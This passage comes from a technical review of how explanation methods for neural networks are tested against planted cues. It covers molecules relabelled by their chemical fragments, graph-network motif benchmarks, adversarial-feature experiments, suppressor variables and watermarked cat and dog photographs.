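However, the model did not rely on the name equally in every review. One trained model correctly labelled 83.1% of positive reviews with a random name and 63.5% with the name associated with negative reviews. The planted name apparently made no difference to the predicted label in about four reviews in five, so a low score for the name may sometimes have been correct. The researchers had already run each review with both names, so they could have checked whether the name scored higher in the reviews where it changed the output more.

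## Molecules relabelled by the fragments they contain

In Sippy and colleagues' data staining, the cue was words already present in the reviews. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) relabelled molecules by the fragments they contained. Their networks predicted the new labels almost perfectly on held-out molecules, but small changes to some molecules led to wrong predictions, which showed that the networks had not fully learned the intended rule.

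Drug researchers train networks to predict which molecules bind to a particular protein, and they also want to know which part of a molecule is responsible. For a real protein, the answer is often unknown. McCloskey and colleagues therefore invented 16 binding rules, each for an imaginary protein, and used them to label real molecules.

### Rules and balanced combinations

The molecules came from Zinc12, a database of purchasable compounds. Each labelling rule combines up to four of ten common fragments using "and", "or" and "not". Under the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", a molecule is labelled as binding if it contains a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens, an oxygen atom between two carbons, and a ring of six carbons. The researchers changed only the labels, not the molecules.

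In a random sample from Zinc12, some fragments would often occur together, and a network could use one as a sign of another. To prevent this, McCloskey and colleagues included 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent fragments in the rule. A rule with three fragments has eight combinations, which makes 9,600 molecules. They kept about 10% of each combination for testing.

Because of this balancing, a high AUC rules out some shortcuts. Suppose a network detects amines and ethers perfectly but does not use phenyl rings or anything associated with them. It cannot separate the molecules with all three fragments from the equally large group with only the amine and the ether, so its AUC is at most 0.93. A network with an AUC of 0.995 must be using the ring or something that tends to accompany it. The AUC cannot distinguish these two cases, because the balancing covers only the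 fragments named in the rule.

For each rule, the researchers trained a graph convolution network and a message passing network. Both are graph networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and pass information between the atoms. Of the 32 networks, 31 had an AUC of at least 0.98 on held-out molecules, and the other had an AUC of 0.94.

### Ranking atoms instead of molecules

McCloskey and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score the atoms, with an empty molecule as the baseline. They added copies of this empty molecule to the training data, half labelled as binding and half as not binding, so that the networks would give it a neutral prediction of 0.5. The networks also take information about pairs of atoms as input, and the researchers split each pair's score equally between its two atoms.

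They then calculated an attribution-AUC for each molecule, which is the chance that a randomly chosen atom from the rule's fragments scores higher than a randomly chosen atom from elsewhere in the molecule. In one example, the six atoms of a phenyl ring scored between 0.07 and 0.29 and every other atom scored 0.03 or less, so the attribution-AUC was 1.

The model AUC is the ordinary AUC, which compares molecules with each other and measures how well the network predicts their labels. The attribution-AUC compares atoms within a molecule and measures how well their scores match the rule. Like the precision that Bastings and colleagues used for text, it depends only on how the scores rank the atoms, not on each atom's share of the total attribution.

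When a rule requires a fragment to be absent, that fragment's atoms should count against binding, so the researchers reverse the signs of the scores before ranking. A molecule without the forbidden fragment has no such atoms to rank, so this part of the measure can only use molecules that contain it. This avoids the problem of explaining an absence, which arose with unmarked bird photographs.

If a rule accepts any of several fragments, or a molecule contains the same fragment more than once, a network may need only one of them to predict the label. The researchers therefore compute the attribution-AUC for every non-empty combination of these fragments and keep the highest value. A molecule with three phenyl rings has seven such combinations.

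Despite this leniency, many scores were low. For "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the graph convolution network had a model AUC of 0.995 but an attribution-AUC of only 0.70. For this type of network, attribution-AUCs were between 0.97 and 1.00 for rules with one fragment and between 0.67 and 0.93 for rules with three or four.

### A faulty method or a faulty network

A low attribution-AUC may mean that Integrated Gradients misrepresents the network or that the network doesn't follow the rule. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues took molecules that the network had classified correctly but whose highest attribution scores fell on the wrong atoms. They made small changes around those atoms without changing whether the molecule satisfied the rule. A network that had learned the rule would classify the changed molecules the same way.

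One molecule contained the required amine, ether and phenyl ring, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. Several other ring atoms also had high scores. The researchers altered these atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20.

Another rule required a fluoride, an unbranched alkane (a plain carbon chain), and either a primary amine or no alcohol. In one molecule with a prediction of 0.97, the carbon of a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen) had a high score, but the rule doesn't involve carbonyls. Changing the double bond to a single bond reduced the prediction to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule.

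The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution-AUC, and concluded that the networks had not learned these rules. The failures show that the networks were not applying the rules exactly, but they are weaker evidence that the misplaced scores were correct, because the researchers reported no comparison with similar changes elsewhere in the molecules.

The carbonyl example has another possible explanation. Changing a carbonyl's double bond to a single one normally creates an alcohol. If it did here, the molecule must have satisfied the rule through a primary amine. The network may have learned that alcohols prevent binding without learning the exception for amines. If so, its mistake involved fragments in the rule, and the original carbonyl may have mattered little.

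The journal version, *Using Attribution to Decode Binding Mechanism in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2019), added a much larger test. The researchers changed the held-out molecules by adding or removing an atom or bond in nearly every chemically valid way, then repeated the process. This produced about 5,000 times as many molecules, each at most two changes from an original. The table gives the results for five of the rules.

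| Rule | Network | AUC, held-out molecules | AUC, edited molecules | Attribution-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No primary amine | Graph convolution | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| | Message passing | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.00 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | Graph convolution | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.77 |
| | Message passing | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | Graph convolution | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.70 |
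| | Message passing | 0.990 | 0.915 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | Graph convolution | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.67 |
| | Message passing | 0.940 | 0.869 | 0.66 |
| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | Graph convolution | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.76 |
| | Message passing | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.62 |

The larger test revealed weaknesses that had not shown up on the held-out molecules. The message passing network's AUC for the last rule fell from 0.980 to 0.812. But the graph convolution network's AUC for "primary amine and ether and phenyl" barely changed, so failures like the fall from 0.97 to 0.20 must have been rare among molecules this similar to the originals.

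Attribution-AUC also did not reliably predict these failures. For "fluoride and carbonyl", the message passing network had an attribution-AUC of only 0.61 but an almost perfect AUC on the edited molecules. For "no primary amine", the same type of network had a perfect attribution-AUC, but its AUC fell to 0.944 on the edited molecules.

McCloskey and colleagues say that the attribution can be more trustworthy than the model, and they assume that Integrated Gradients is faithful. The table does not support that assumption for every rule. Splitting each pair's score between its two atoms could be one source of error. If a network uses the relation between a fluorine and an atom outside the rule, the outside atom gets half the score, so it could rank highly even when the network applied the rule correctly.

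### A rule proposed for a real protein

McCloskey and colleagues recommend the same procedure for checking whether a network could learn a proposed rule from a real dataset. They tried it on molecules collected for ADRB2, a protein that some asthma drugs target. The proposed rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged nitrogen. Of the 15,224 molecules, 934 satisfied it.

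A graph convolution network trained on these labels had a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution-AUC of 0.11, so the atoms in the rule usually ranked below the others. Only the charged nitrogen group consistently ranked high. When the researchers changed a molecule slightly so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the predicted probability of binding fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

Each training batch had equal numbers of positive and negative molecules, but the combinations of fragments were not balanced. Few negatives may have contained the nitrogen group without satisfying the rest of the rule, in which case the network could have scored well by using only part of the rule.

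### Why the accuracy ceiling does not apply

These results don't contradict the accuracy ceiling, which holds only when the cue is independent of the natural content. Random relabelling ensures this independence, but McCloskey and colleagues derived each label from the molecule's own structure, and other parts of that structure could help predict the label.

Suppose a rule requires a phenyl ring, and half the molecules have one. If some other group occurs in 98% of the molecules with a ring and 2% of those without, a network that uses only this group will be right 98% of the time. The highest accuracy a network can reach without using the ring is therefore at least 98%, and it could be higher if other groups also help. Without knowing all these associations, nobody can say what accuracy would show that a network uses the ring. Data that keeps all its original labels has the same problem.

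The association arises because chemists decide which compounds to make and test, so a database is not a random sample of all possible molecules. Held-out molecules from the same database have the same associations, so a larger test set of this kind would not reveal the problem. The edited molecules are more informative because changing single atoms and bonds can break an association.

A planted cue is also easier to remove. A researcher can erase a watermark and get the original photograph back, but removing a ring from the middle of a molecule may split it in two. The atoms next to a ring also have different bonds than they would without it, so the network's information about these atoms can reveal the ring, much as the outline of the hole revealed the dog in Adebayo and colleagues' images.

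Researchers could take molecules without fluorine, label each one by a coin toss, and replace a hydrogen atom with fluorine in those labelled positive. A network that ignored this substitution would be right half the time on average. This would test how networks detect an added atom, but not whether they can learn a binding rule from the molecules chemists have collected.

### Inactive molecules with some of the required fragments

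Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, investigated flaws in the data. They made four datasets from Zinc12, each with 600 active and 600 inactive molecules. They labelled a molecule active if it contained three particular fragments. They used three classifiers, all simpler than graph networks, that take fingerprints as input. A fingerprint is a list of 2,048 numbers recording which small structures a molecule contains.

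To explain a prediction, the researchers searched for a subset of the fingerprint that alone gave almost the same predicted probability, then traced its entries back to the atoms. Many of the models had very high AUCs but matched the rules poorly. Like McCloskey and colleagues, the researchers used the misplaced scores to construct molecules that the models misclassified.

In one dataset, active molecules had to contain an alkyne (two carbons with a triple bond), a benzene ring and a hydroxyl group. Although every active molecule had a benzene ring, benzene was not among the 20 features most strongly correlated with activity, probably because many inactive molecules also contained this common ring. The models often gave benzene too little weight.

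Sundar and Colwell therefore added fragment-matched decoys, which are inactive molecules that contain some but not all of the required fragments. If a decoy has an alkyne and a hydroxyl but no benzene, a model has to detect the missing ring to classify it correctly. The new inactive set included 150 ordinary molecules, 150 with the first two fragments and 150 with the last two. The paper mentions no group with only the first and third. Without such a group, a model could separate the classes using just those two fragments.

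With decoys, the explanations missed fewer relevant atoms. But they still highlighted many irrelevant atoms, and the researchers could still construct molecules that fooled the models. They conclude that decoys are necessary but not sufficient. The earlier graph networks support the claim that decoys are not sufficient, because the balanced datasets already contained inactive molecules with every partial combination of fragments.

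The remaining errors came largely from associations with fragments outside the rule. Ethers often occurred with both benzene and alkynes, so they correlated with activity and the explanations highlighted them. Sundar and Colwell measured how often features occur together in 4 million molecules from Zinc12 and adjusted the correlations in their dataset accordingly. The three strongest remaining correlations were between the alkyne, the benzene ring and the hydroxyl, which are the fragments in the rule. But this recovered the rule from the statistics of the data, not from a trained model, so it doesn't show what any of the models used.

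They also argue that if two accurate models have different explanations for the same molecule, at least one explanation must be wrong. That is true if an explanation is supposed to give the binding rule, but if it is supposed to describe the model, both can be right because the models may use different evidence.

In *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022), Poelking, Chessari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in real binding data. They trained models on small molecules that laboratories had tested against proteins, including molecules confirmed not to bind. The average AUC was only about 0.75, but the highlighted parts of the molecules agreed well with those that experts had marked independently. When they replaced the confirmed non-binders with untested decoys, the AUC rose considerably. Easier negatives can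 therefore raise the AUC without giving a better account of the chemistry.

### Graph networks that bypass a planted motif

*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a newer benchmark, also uses real molecules whose labels have known reasons, and it reports limitations in current explanation methods for graph networks. But a network may predict a molecule's label for a reason other than the one that determined it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raise this objection to the usual tests of explanations for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Many of these tests plant a motif, a small pattern of connected points, in a random graph and treat it as the correct explanation. If the network solves the task another way, a faithful explanation gets a low score.

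*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes several ways that scoring an explanation against a marked answer can mislead. An accurate explanation can score badly because the graph contains more than one sufficient explanation and the network uses one the researcher has not marked, or because a weak network uses entirely different evidence. In some benchmarks, a randomly chosen node or edge may match the marked answer, so a good score means little.

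A common motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds that for several types of point, the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. It recommends searching for the most compact motif that is enough for the correct prediction and using that as the correct answer, to avoid penalising an explanation for leaving out unnecessary parts. But if the square and the triangle are each sufficient, the search cannot show which one the network used.

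Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, tested three types of graph network on one dataset of random graphs, each with either a house or a five-point ring attached. The networks had to identify which shape was attached, and all three were right every time. But a house has one more connection than a ring, so graphs with a house average 2.08 connections per point and graphs with a ring average exactly 2. A network can solve the task from this average without recognising either shape.

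Using the same measure as attribution-AUC, the researchers compared each network's Integrated Gradients scores with two possible answers, one marking the motif and the other marking every point with more than three connections.

| Network | Match with the motif | Match with highly connected points |
|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 1.000 | 0.412 |
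| Graph convolution network | 0.893 | 0.958 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the echo state network used the average and the other two networks used the motif. The scores fit this conclusion well except for the graph convolution network, whose scores matched the highly connected points slightly better than the motif.

The accuracy ceiling still holds for this dataset, because the random part of the graph carries no information about which motif is attached. Perfect accuracy therefore proves that the predictions depend on the motif, but not that they depend on its shape. A network that uses the average also combines the motif's connections with all the others, so a faithful explanation can score nodes outside the motif highly.

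Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) show in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* how much the choice of network can affect such scores in chest X-rays. They fine-tuned one network so that its GradCAM maps would fall inside the areas radiologists had marked, and another so that its maps would fall outside them. For one lung condition, the networks had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83, but the first network's maps hit the marked area in 58% of cases and the second's in 3%. The training targeted the heat maps directly, so it may have changed them more than it changed the evidence the networks used.

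As a remedy, Faber and colleagues proposed three new test tasks, on infection, community detection and negative evidence (information that counts against a label). According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), they tested five explanation methods on networks with accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. A better task can remove some alternative solutions, but changing the input directly is still the clearest way to check what a particular network uses. In the house and ring dataset, adding one connection to the random part of a graph with a ring would raise the average to 2.08 without creating a house. A network that uses the average should then change its answer, while one that recognises the house should not.

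## What a network may use in place of the intended cue

A network that beats the accuracy ceiling must be using some difference that planting the cue created between the classes, but not necessarily the one the researcher intended. It may use only part of the cue, or a faint by-product of adding it. It may also combine the cue with natural content that predicts nothing by itself. In each case, a heat map that correctly shows what the network uses can look wrong.

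### Part of the cue

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images, one for each class. The first showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The second showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The researchers intended both objects in each image to count as the correct explanation, and the network classified both images correctly.

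They then split each image in two, with the central object in one half and the edge object in the other. The network got both edge objects right but only one of the two central objects. They concluded that it had completely ignored the central objects.

A network could tell the two images apart by the shape in the centre, the shape at the edge or the position of the edge object. The paper relates this to the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate while using different information. The effect is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

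The experiment is tiny, and a network that guessed at random on the four half-images would produce the same scores one time in eight. Scoring 50% on the central objects also doesn't show that a network ignores them, because any network that gives both the same label gets that score, even if they affect its output. For example, suppose a network adds 4 points for a round object at the edge and subtracts 4 for a rectangle there. It adds 1 point for a round central object and subtracts 1 for a rectangular one, then adds a constant 2, and predicts the second class if the total is above zero. The full images get totals of −3 and 7, and the edge objects alone get −2 and 6, so all four predictions are right. The central objects alone get 1 and 3, so the network puts both in the second class and scores 50%.

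The general point holds regardless of this experiment, because a network trained on such data doesn't need to use both objects. Similarly, one article was enough to determine the label of a beer review.

Zhang and colleagues count the work of Zhou and colleagues among studies that assume a network learns the intended association. The criticism is fair if it is aimed at the claim that a network uses the whole cue region, because the accuracy ceiling supports only the claim that the network uses something in that region. For example, the network might use only the edge objects. Random relabelling rules out models that do not use the cue, but it does not determine which of the remaining, equally accurate models the network learns.

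The watermark in the bird experiments consisted of "IMG" in white and four random digits in black. A network could detect the white letters and ignore the digits. A faithful heat map would then highlight only the letters, and its attribution share would still be 100%, because the letters lie inside the cue region. A measure that also required the heat map to cover the digits would wrongly give this heat map a lower score.

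### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that they would know exactly which pixels it uses. In their main task, an image contains several patches, each a different colour, on a plain background. The network must identify the colour that covers the most pixels. It compares every pixel with each colour, counts the matches and outputs the colour with the highest count.

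The checks use ordinary network operations. Let relu(*z*) equal *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number *x*, the expression

relu(relu(*x* − *i*) − relu(*x* − *i* − 1))

equals 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 if it is not. Taking the result for *i* = *N* − 1 and subtracting the result for *i* = *N* leaves 1 only when *x* is exactly *N*. A pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network adds up three such results, subtracts 2 and applies relu again. The answer is 1 only if all three numbers match the colour. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

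Removing any pixel from a patch lowers the count for the patch's colour by one, so every patch pixel matters equally. The researchers could therefore measure both precision, which here is the same as the attribution share, and recall, which falls if a heat map leaves out part of the patches. Penalising omissions is fair here because the network uses every patch pixel.

The two measures combine into a single score from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the actual background, a dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour). LIME passed or failed depending on the software that cut the image into pieces.

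The correct answer depends on a comparison with the plain background. A background pixel also affects the count, since painting it red would add one to the red total. Integrated Gradients makes the same comparison when its baseline is the true background, so some of its advantage comes from how the correct answer is defined.

The other limitation is that these networks are untrained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully resemble a trained network, and they treat the test as a basic check. A method that fails it is not reliable for every network of this type, but a method that passes may still fail on others. Relabelling tests trained networks but, unlike this design, cannot show which pixels within the cue region they use.

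### Traces that planting leaves behind

Adding a cue can also change an image in ways the researcher did not intend. For example, a network might detect the sharp edges of a pasted patch instead of what the patch shows. The edges are inside the cue region, so the attribution share is still a fair measure, but the researcher would be wrong to say that the network recognised the patch's content.

A trace outside the intended region does more damage. The central dimming and the hue shift in the bird experiments would normally require converting a photograph's colours to another format and back. If a researcher converted only the images with the positive label, rounding could change pixels all over these images by one step in 255. A network might then classify a bird from a corner that the researcher thought was untouched, and a faithful heat map would highlight that corner and get a low score.

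Nothing suggests that this happened in the bird experiments. A researcher can prevent it by converting every image, including those without a cue, and can check for it by comparing each file with its original pixel by pixel.

People could not see such a trace, but networks can learn from changes that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, demonstrated this with adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. They picked a new class for a training photograph, adjusted its pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat".

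For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the limit on the total change to an image was equivalent to changing each of its 3,072 numbers by about 0.9% of the full range. The researchers trained new networks on the altered photographs and tested them on unaltered ones with their true labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two relabelled datasets. In one, each image's new class was chosen at random, so the visible content did not predict the label before the pixels were altered. Networks trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

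In the other set, every image of a given class got the same new label. The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly, but a network that had learned "dogs are labelled cat" would call every dog in the test set a cat. Yet accuracy on the unmodified test images was 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for Restricted ImageNet. The networks must often have followed the invisible changes even though the visible content was just as predictive in training.

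The fixed relabelling gives the stronger evidence. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen coarse features of the new class, though it cannot reverse such features. A linear classifier that used only ten of these features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the randomly relabelled images. When trained on the images with fixed relabelling, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance.

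### Perturbations that do not transfer

The perturbations in these experiments worked partly because they resembled patterns in real photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed different perturbations to fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. They made a newly trained network choose the intended class at most 1.7% of the time. For standard perturbations, the rate was 52.1% or 82.5%, depending on how he limited their size.

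Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. Networks trained on his perturbations classified less than 3% of the unmodified images correctly. They assigned over 70% to the relabelled class, so they had learned mainly from the visible content.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that real patterns in the data are at least partly responsible for networks' vulnerability, not that all adversarial examples use them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and added a randomly relabelled set with perturbations of Nakkiran's kind. The table gives accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images with their true labels. Nakkiran's two figures are for his two ways of limiting the perturbation's size.

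| Perturbation and relabelling | Ilyas and colleagues | Nakkiran | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random | 63.3% | not tested | 62.0% |
| Standard, fixed | 43.7% | 23.7%, 33.2% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring, random | not tested | not tested | 11.3% |
| Non-transferring, fixed | not tested | 2.5%, 2.8% | 7.8% |

Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images slightly, as they had done during training. With standard perturbations, the network still chose the class the perturbation was meant to produce for 95.1% of the images. With non-transferring perturbations, it returned to the correct class for 85.7%. The researchers call the non-transferring perturbations "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular network, but expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum.

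The test images had no perturbations, so the low scores in the table do not show that networks cannot learn from a meaningless trace. A network that had learned to classify by a trace found only in the altered images would score about 10% on the test images, and so would a network that had learned nothing. Distinguishing the two would require testing them on new images altered in the same way, as the planted-cue experiments do.

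The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues show that invisible changes can carry enough information to train a network, but not how often accidental traces do. An algorithm chose those changes to affect a network strongly, whereas rounding errors are not chosen for their effect. Some networks in the bird experiments may have missed even a visible cue.

### Natural content that predicts nothing by itself

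After relabelling at *r* = 0.5, the natural content alone cannot predict the label, but it can still be useful in combination with the cue. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it helps a model remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

An invented example, not taken from any of the papers, resembles the central dimming in the bird experiments. Each image is a plain grey square whose brightness is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A coin toss decides the label, and if it is positive, the centre becomes darker by 0.2. (The scale can go below zero, as pixel values usually do after the standard rescaling.)

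A network that sees only the centre can reach at most 60% accuracy. Undimmed centres range from 0 to 1 and dimmed ones from −0.2 to 0.8, so a value above 0.8 must come from an undimmed image and a value below 0 from a dimmed one. These cases make up 20% of images. Every value between 0 and 0.8 is equally likely with either label, so the network can only guess on the other 80%, and its expected accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5.

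A network given only the surroundings can't exceed 50% accuracy, because their brightness is unrelated to the label. But a network given both parts can be right every time by checking whether the centre is darker than its surroundings. For example, a centre with brightness 0.5 is undimmed if the surroundings are also 0.5, and dimmed if they are 0.7.

In this example, the cue region is the centre, and without the surroundings the best accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. The surroundings show how bright the centre would have been without dimming, although on their own they carry no information about whether it was dimmed. Zhou and colleagues are therefore wrong, for cues of this kind, to say that features outside the cue region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance".

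The statement would be right if the content of the cue region always determined the label, because nothing else could then add information. This is true of the beer reviews, where the articles are all "the" or all "a", and nearly true of a watermark that is easy to read.

The accuracy ceiling is unaffected. A network that ignored the dimming would still be right only half the time, so high accuracy still proves that the network relies on the cue. The 2*p* − 1 minimum for predictions that follow the cue also holds. However, the network's reliance on the cue does not prove that it uses nothing else.

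### What a faithful heat map would show

Suppose a network averages the brightness of the surroundings, subtracts the average brightness of the centre and predicts "positive" if the difference is above 0.1. Its weights add up to 1 on the surrounding pixels and −1 on the central pixels. The plain gradient therefore gives the cue region an attribution share of 50%, whatever the region's size. That share describes the network accurately, although the expected share in the bird experiments was close to 100%.

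The Shapley calculation that Zhou and colleagues used for accuracy also gives less than 100%. If the centre joins first, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and if it joins second, from 50% to 100%. The centre's average contribution is therefore 30 of the 50 points, or 60%. Zhou and colleagues got 100% for a perfect network at *r* = 0.5 because they assumed that the content of the cue region alone determines the label.

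*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) restates two examples that Haufe and other researchers published in 2014. In one, the first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. If the correlation is *c* and the noise in the two features has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear model gives the second feature −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the first. With *c* = 0.8 and *s*₁ twice as large as *s*₂, the second feature's weight is 1.6 times as large as the first's in absolute value, even though the second feature is unrelated to the label.

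Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, work through a version with no other noise:

*x*₁ = *a*₁*y* + *d*₁*ρ* and *x*₂ = *d*₂*ρ*,

where *y* is the label and *ρ* is the irrelevant variation. A model that gives *x*₁ the weight 1/*a*₁ and *x*₂ the weight −*d*₁/(*a*₁*d*₂) recovers *y* exactly. For the dimmed squares, *x*₁ is the centre, *x*₂ the surroundings and *ρ* the brightness, so *a*₁ = −0.2 and *d*₁ = *d*₂ = 1. The weights are then −5 for the centre and 5 for the surroundings.

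They illustrate the danger with a disease that is equally common in both sexes. A marker in the body reveals it, but the marker's normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who saw that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

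Wilming and colleagues say a feature can be important because it influences the model's decision or because it is statistically related to the label. They argue that an explanation should highlight only features with that statistical relation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives attribution scores for a simple two-feature classification problem and finds that several methods cannot give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. According to Haufe and colleagues, the methods that assign importance to suppressors include the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation.

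Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Someone looking for signs of a disease should not be led to an unrelated feature. But someone who wants to know what could change a network's predictions should be told about the surroundings of the dimmed squares, because the network would fail on images cropped to the centre.

A method can satisfy the first user but fail the second. For linear models, Wilming and colleagues describe a score based on how each feature varies with the model's output, rather than on the feature's weight. In the dimming example, this score is zero for the surroundings, so the cue region would get 100% of the attribution. Yet changing only the surroundings can reverse the prediction.

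The same thing may have affected some of the bird results. The dimming was strongest in the middle of the disc and faded towards its edge, so a network might recognise this pattern without looking outside the disc. Otherwise it would need to compare the disc with the rest of the photograph. In the grey squares, the centre alone allows an accuracy of 50% plus half the amount of dimming, which is 55% for a dimming of 0.1 and 65% for 0.3, the weakest and strongest levels in the visibility test. With peripheral blur, a network could likewise use the sharp centre, which is outside the cue region, to tell added blur from a photograph that was soft all over.

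The suppressor need not be a natural feature. *Feature salience* points out that a watermark unrelated to the label could act as a suppressor if it covers part of an animal, because a network could use the watermark to remove its effect on the animal's pixels.

### Checks that change the image

A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by changing the held-out images and watching the trained network's output, but not from its accuracy alone. The most basic check is to flip the cue in each image and count how many predictions change with it.

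Flipping the cue does not rule out that the network relies on a by-product of the software, because the software may add or remove both together. The researcher should also run the software with the cue's strength set to zero. If the software then converts the colours and converts them back without dimming anything, a prediction that depends on the dimming should stay the same.

The table shows what to expect from three hypothetical networks trained on photographs with dimmed centres, assuming the researcher converted only the positive images during training. In the last column, the researcher keeps the centre pixels and replaces the surroundings with those from another image.

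| What the network uses | Flip the dimming and conversion | Convert without dimming | Replace the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of the dimming inside the disc | Prediction changes | No change | No change |
| The contrast between the centre and its surroundings | Prediction changes | No change | Often changes |
| Rounding traces across the image | Prediction changes | Changes for undimmed images | Often changes |

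To find out which part of a cue a network uses, the researcher can remove the parts one at a time. This works badly if either part is enough by itself, as with the OR function, so the researcher should also test each part alone and test combinations of parts that point to different classes.

In the two-image experiment from *AttributionLab*, a rectangle in the centre could appear with a round object at the edge. In the points example for that experiment, replacing the central rectangle with a round object raises the first image's total from −3 to −1 but doesn't change the predicted class. Recording the network's numerical output as well as its predicted class is therefore useful, because the class alone would not show that the central object matters.

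Removing parts of an image also makes it unfamiliar to the network. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by building a version of their hand-set network that behaves erratically on new colours. They ranked attribution methods by their scores on deletion and insertion tests, and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. The rank correlation was lower with the erratic network than with the well-behaved one, falling from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion. A researcher who planted a watermark can avoid much of this problem by restoring the photograph's original pixels instead of painting over the text.

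Swapping the natural content around a fixed cue reveals whether the network also uses that content. But "fixed" can mean either that the researcher applies the same dimming or that the dimmed centre keeps the same brightness. If the researcher applies the same dimming to a brighter grey square, both the centre and the surroundings become brighter, so a network that compares them gives the same answer. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about their simplest example, in which changing the suppressor also changes the other feature, and the two effects cancel out in the model's output.

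A researcher can detect the influence of the surroundings only by changing them while keeping the centre's pixels the same. Combining the centres and surroundings of the grey squares at random would lower the accuracy of the network with the 0.1 threshold from 100% to 59.5%. A network that used only the centre would keep its accuracy of at most 60%.

Most of these combinations, such as a bright centre in a dark square, would look unlike the training images. Matched pairs avoid this problem. An undimmed square of brightness 0.5 and a dimmed one of brightness 0.7 have identical centres, and both are ordinary images from the dataset. If a network labels both correctly, only the surroundings can account for the different labels, so a faithful heat map should not put all the importance on the centre.

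## Attribution to watermarks that do and do not predict the label

A heat-map method that marks anything bright or sharp-edged will highlight a watermark whether or not the network uses it. The bird photographs cannot reveal this fault, because every network in the main results relied on its cue. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for it by keeping the true labels and varying only how well a watermark predicted them.

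### Three versions of the same photographs

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with some text, always in the same place near the top of the image.

- In the predictive set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
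- In the clean set, no image has it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set and tested them on new images from all three. The table gives the average AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on predictive set | Tested on balanced set | Tested on clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive set | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced set | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean set | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

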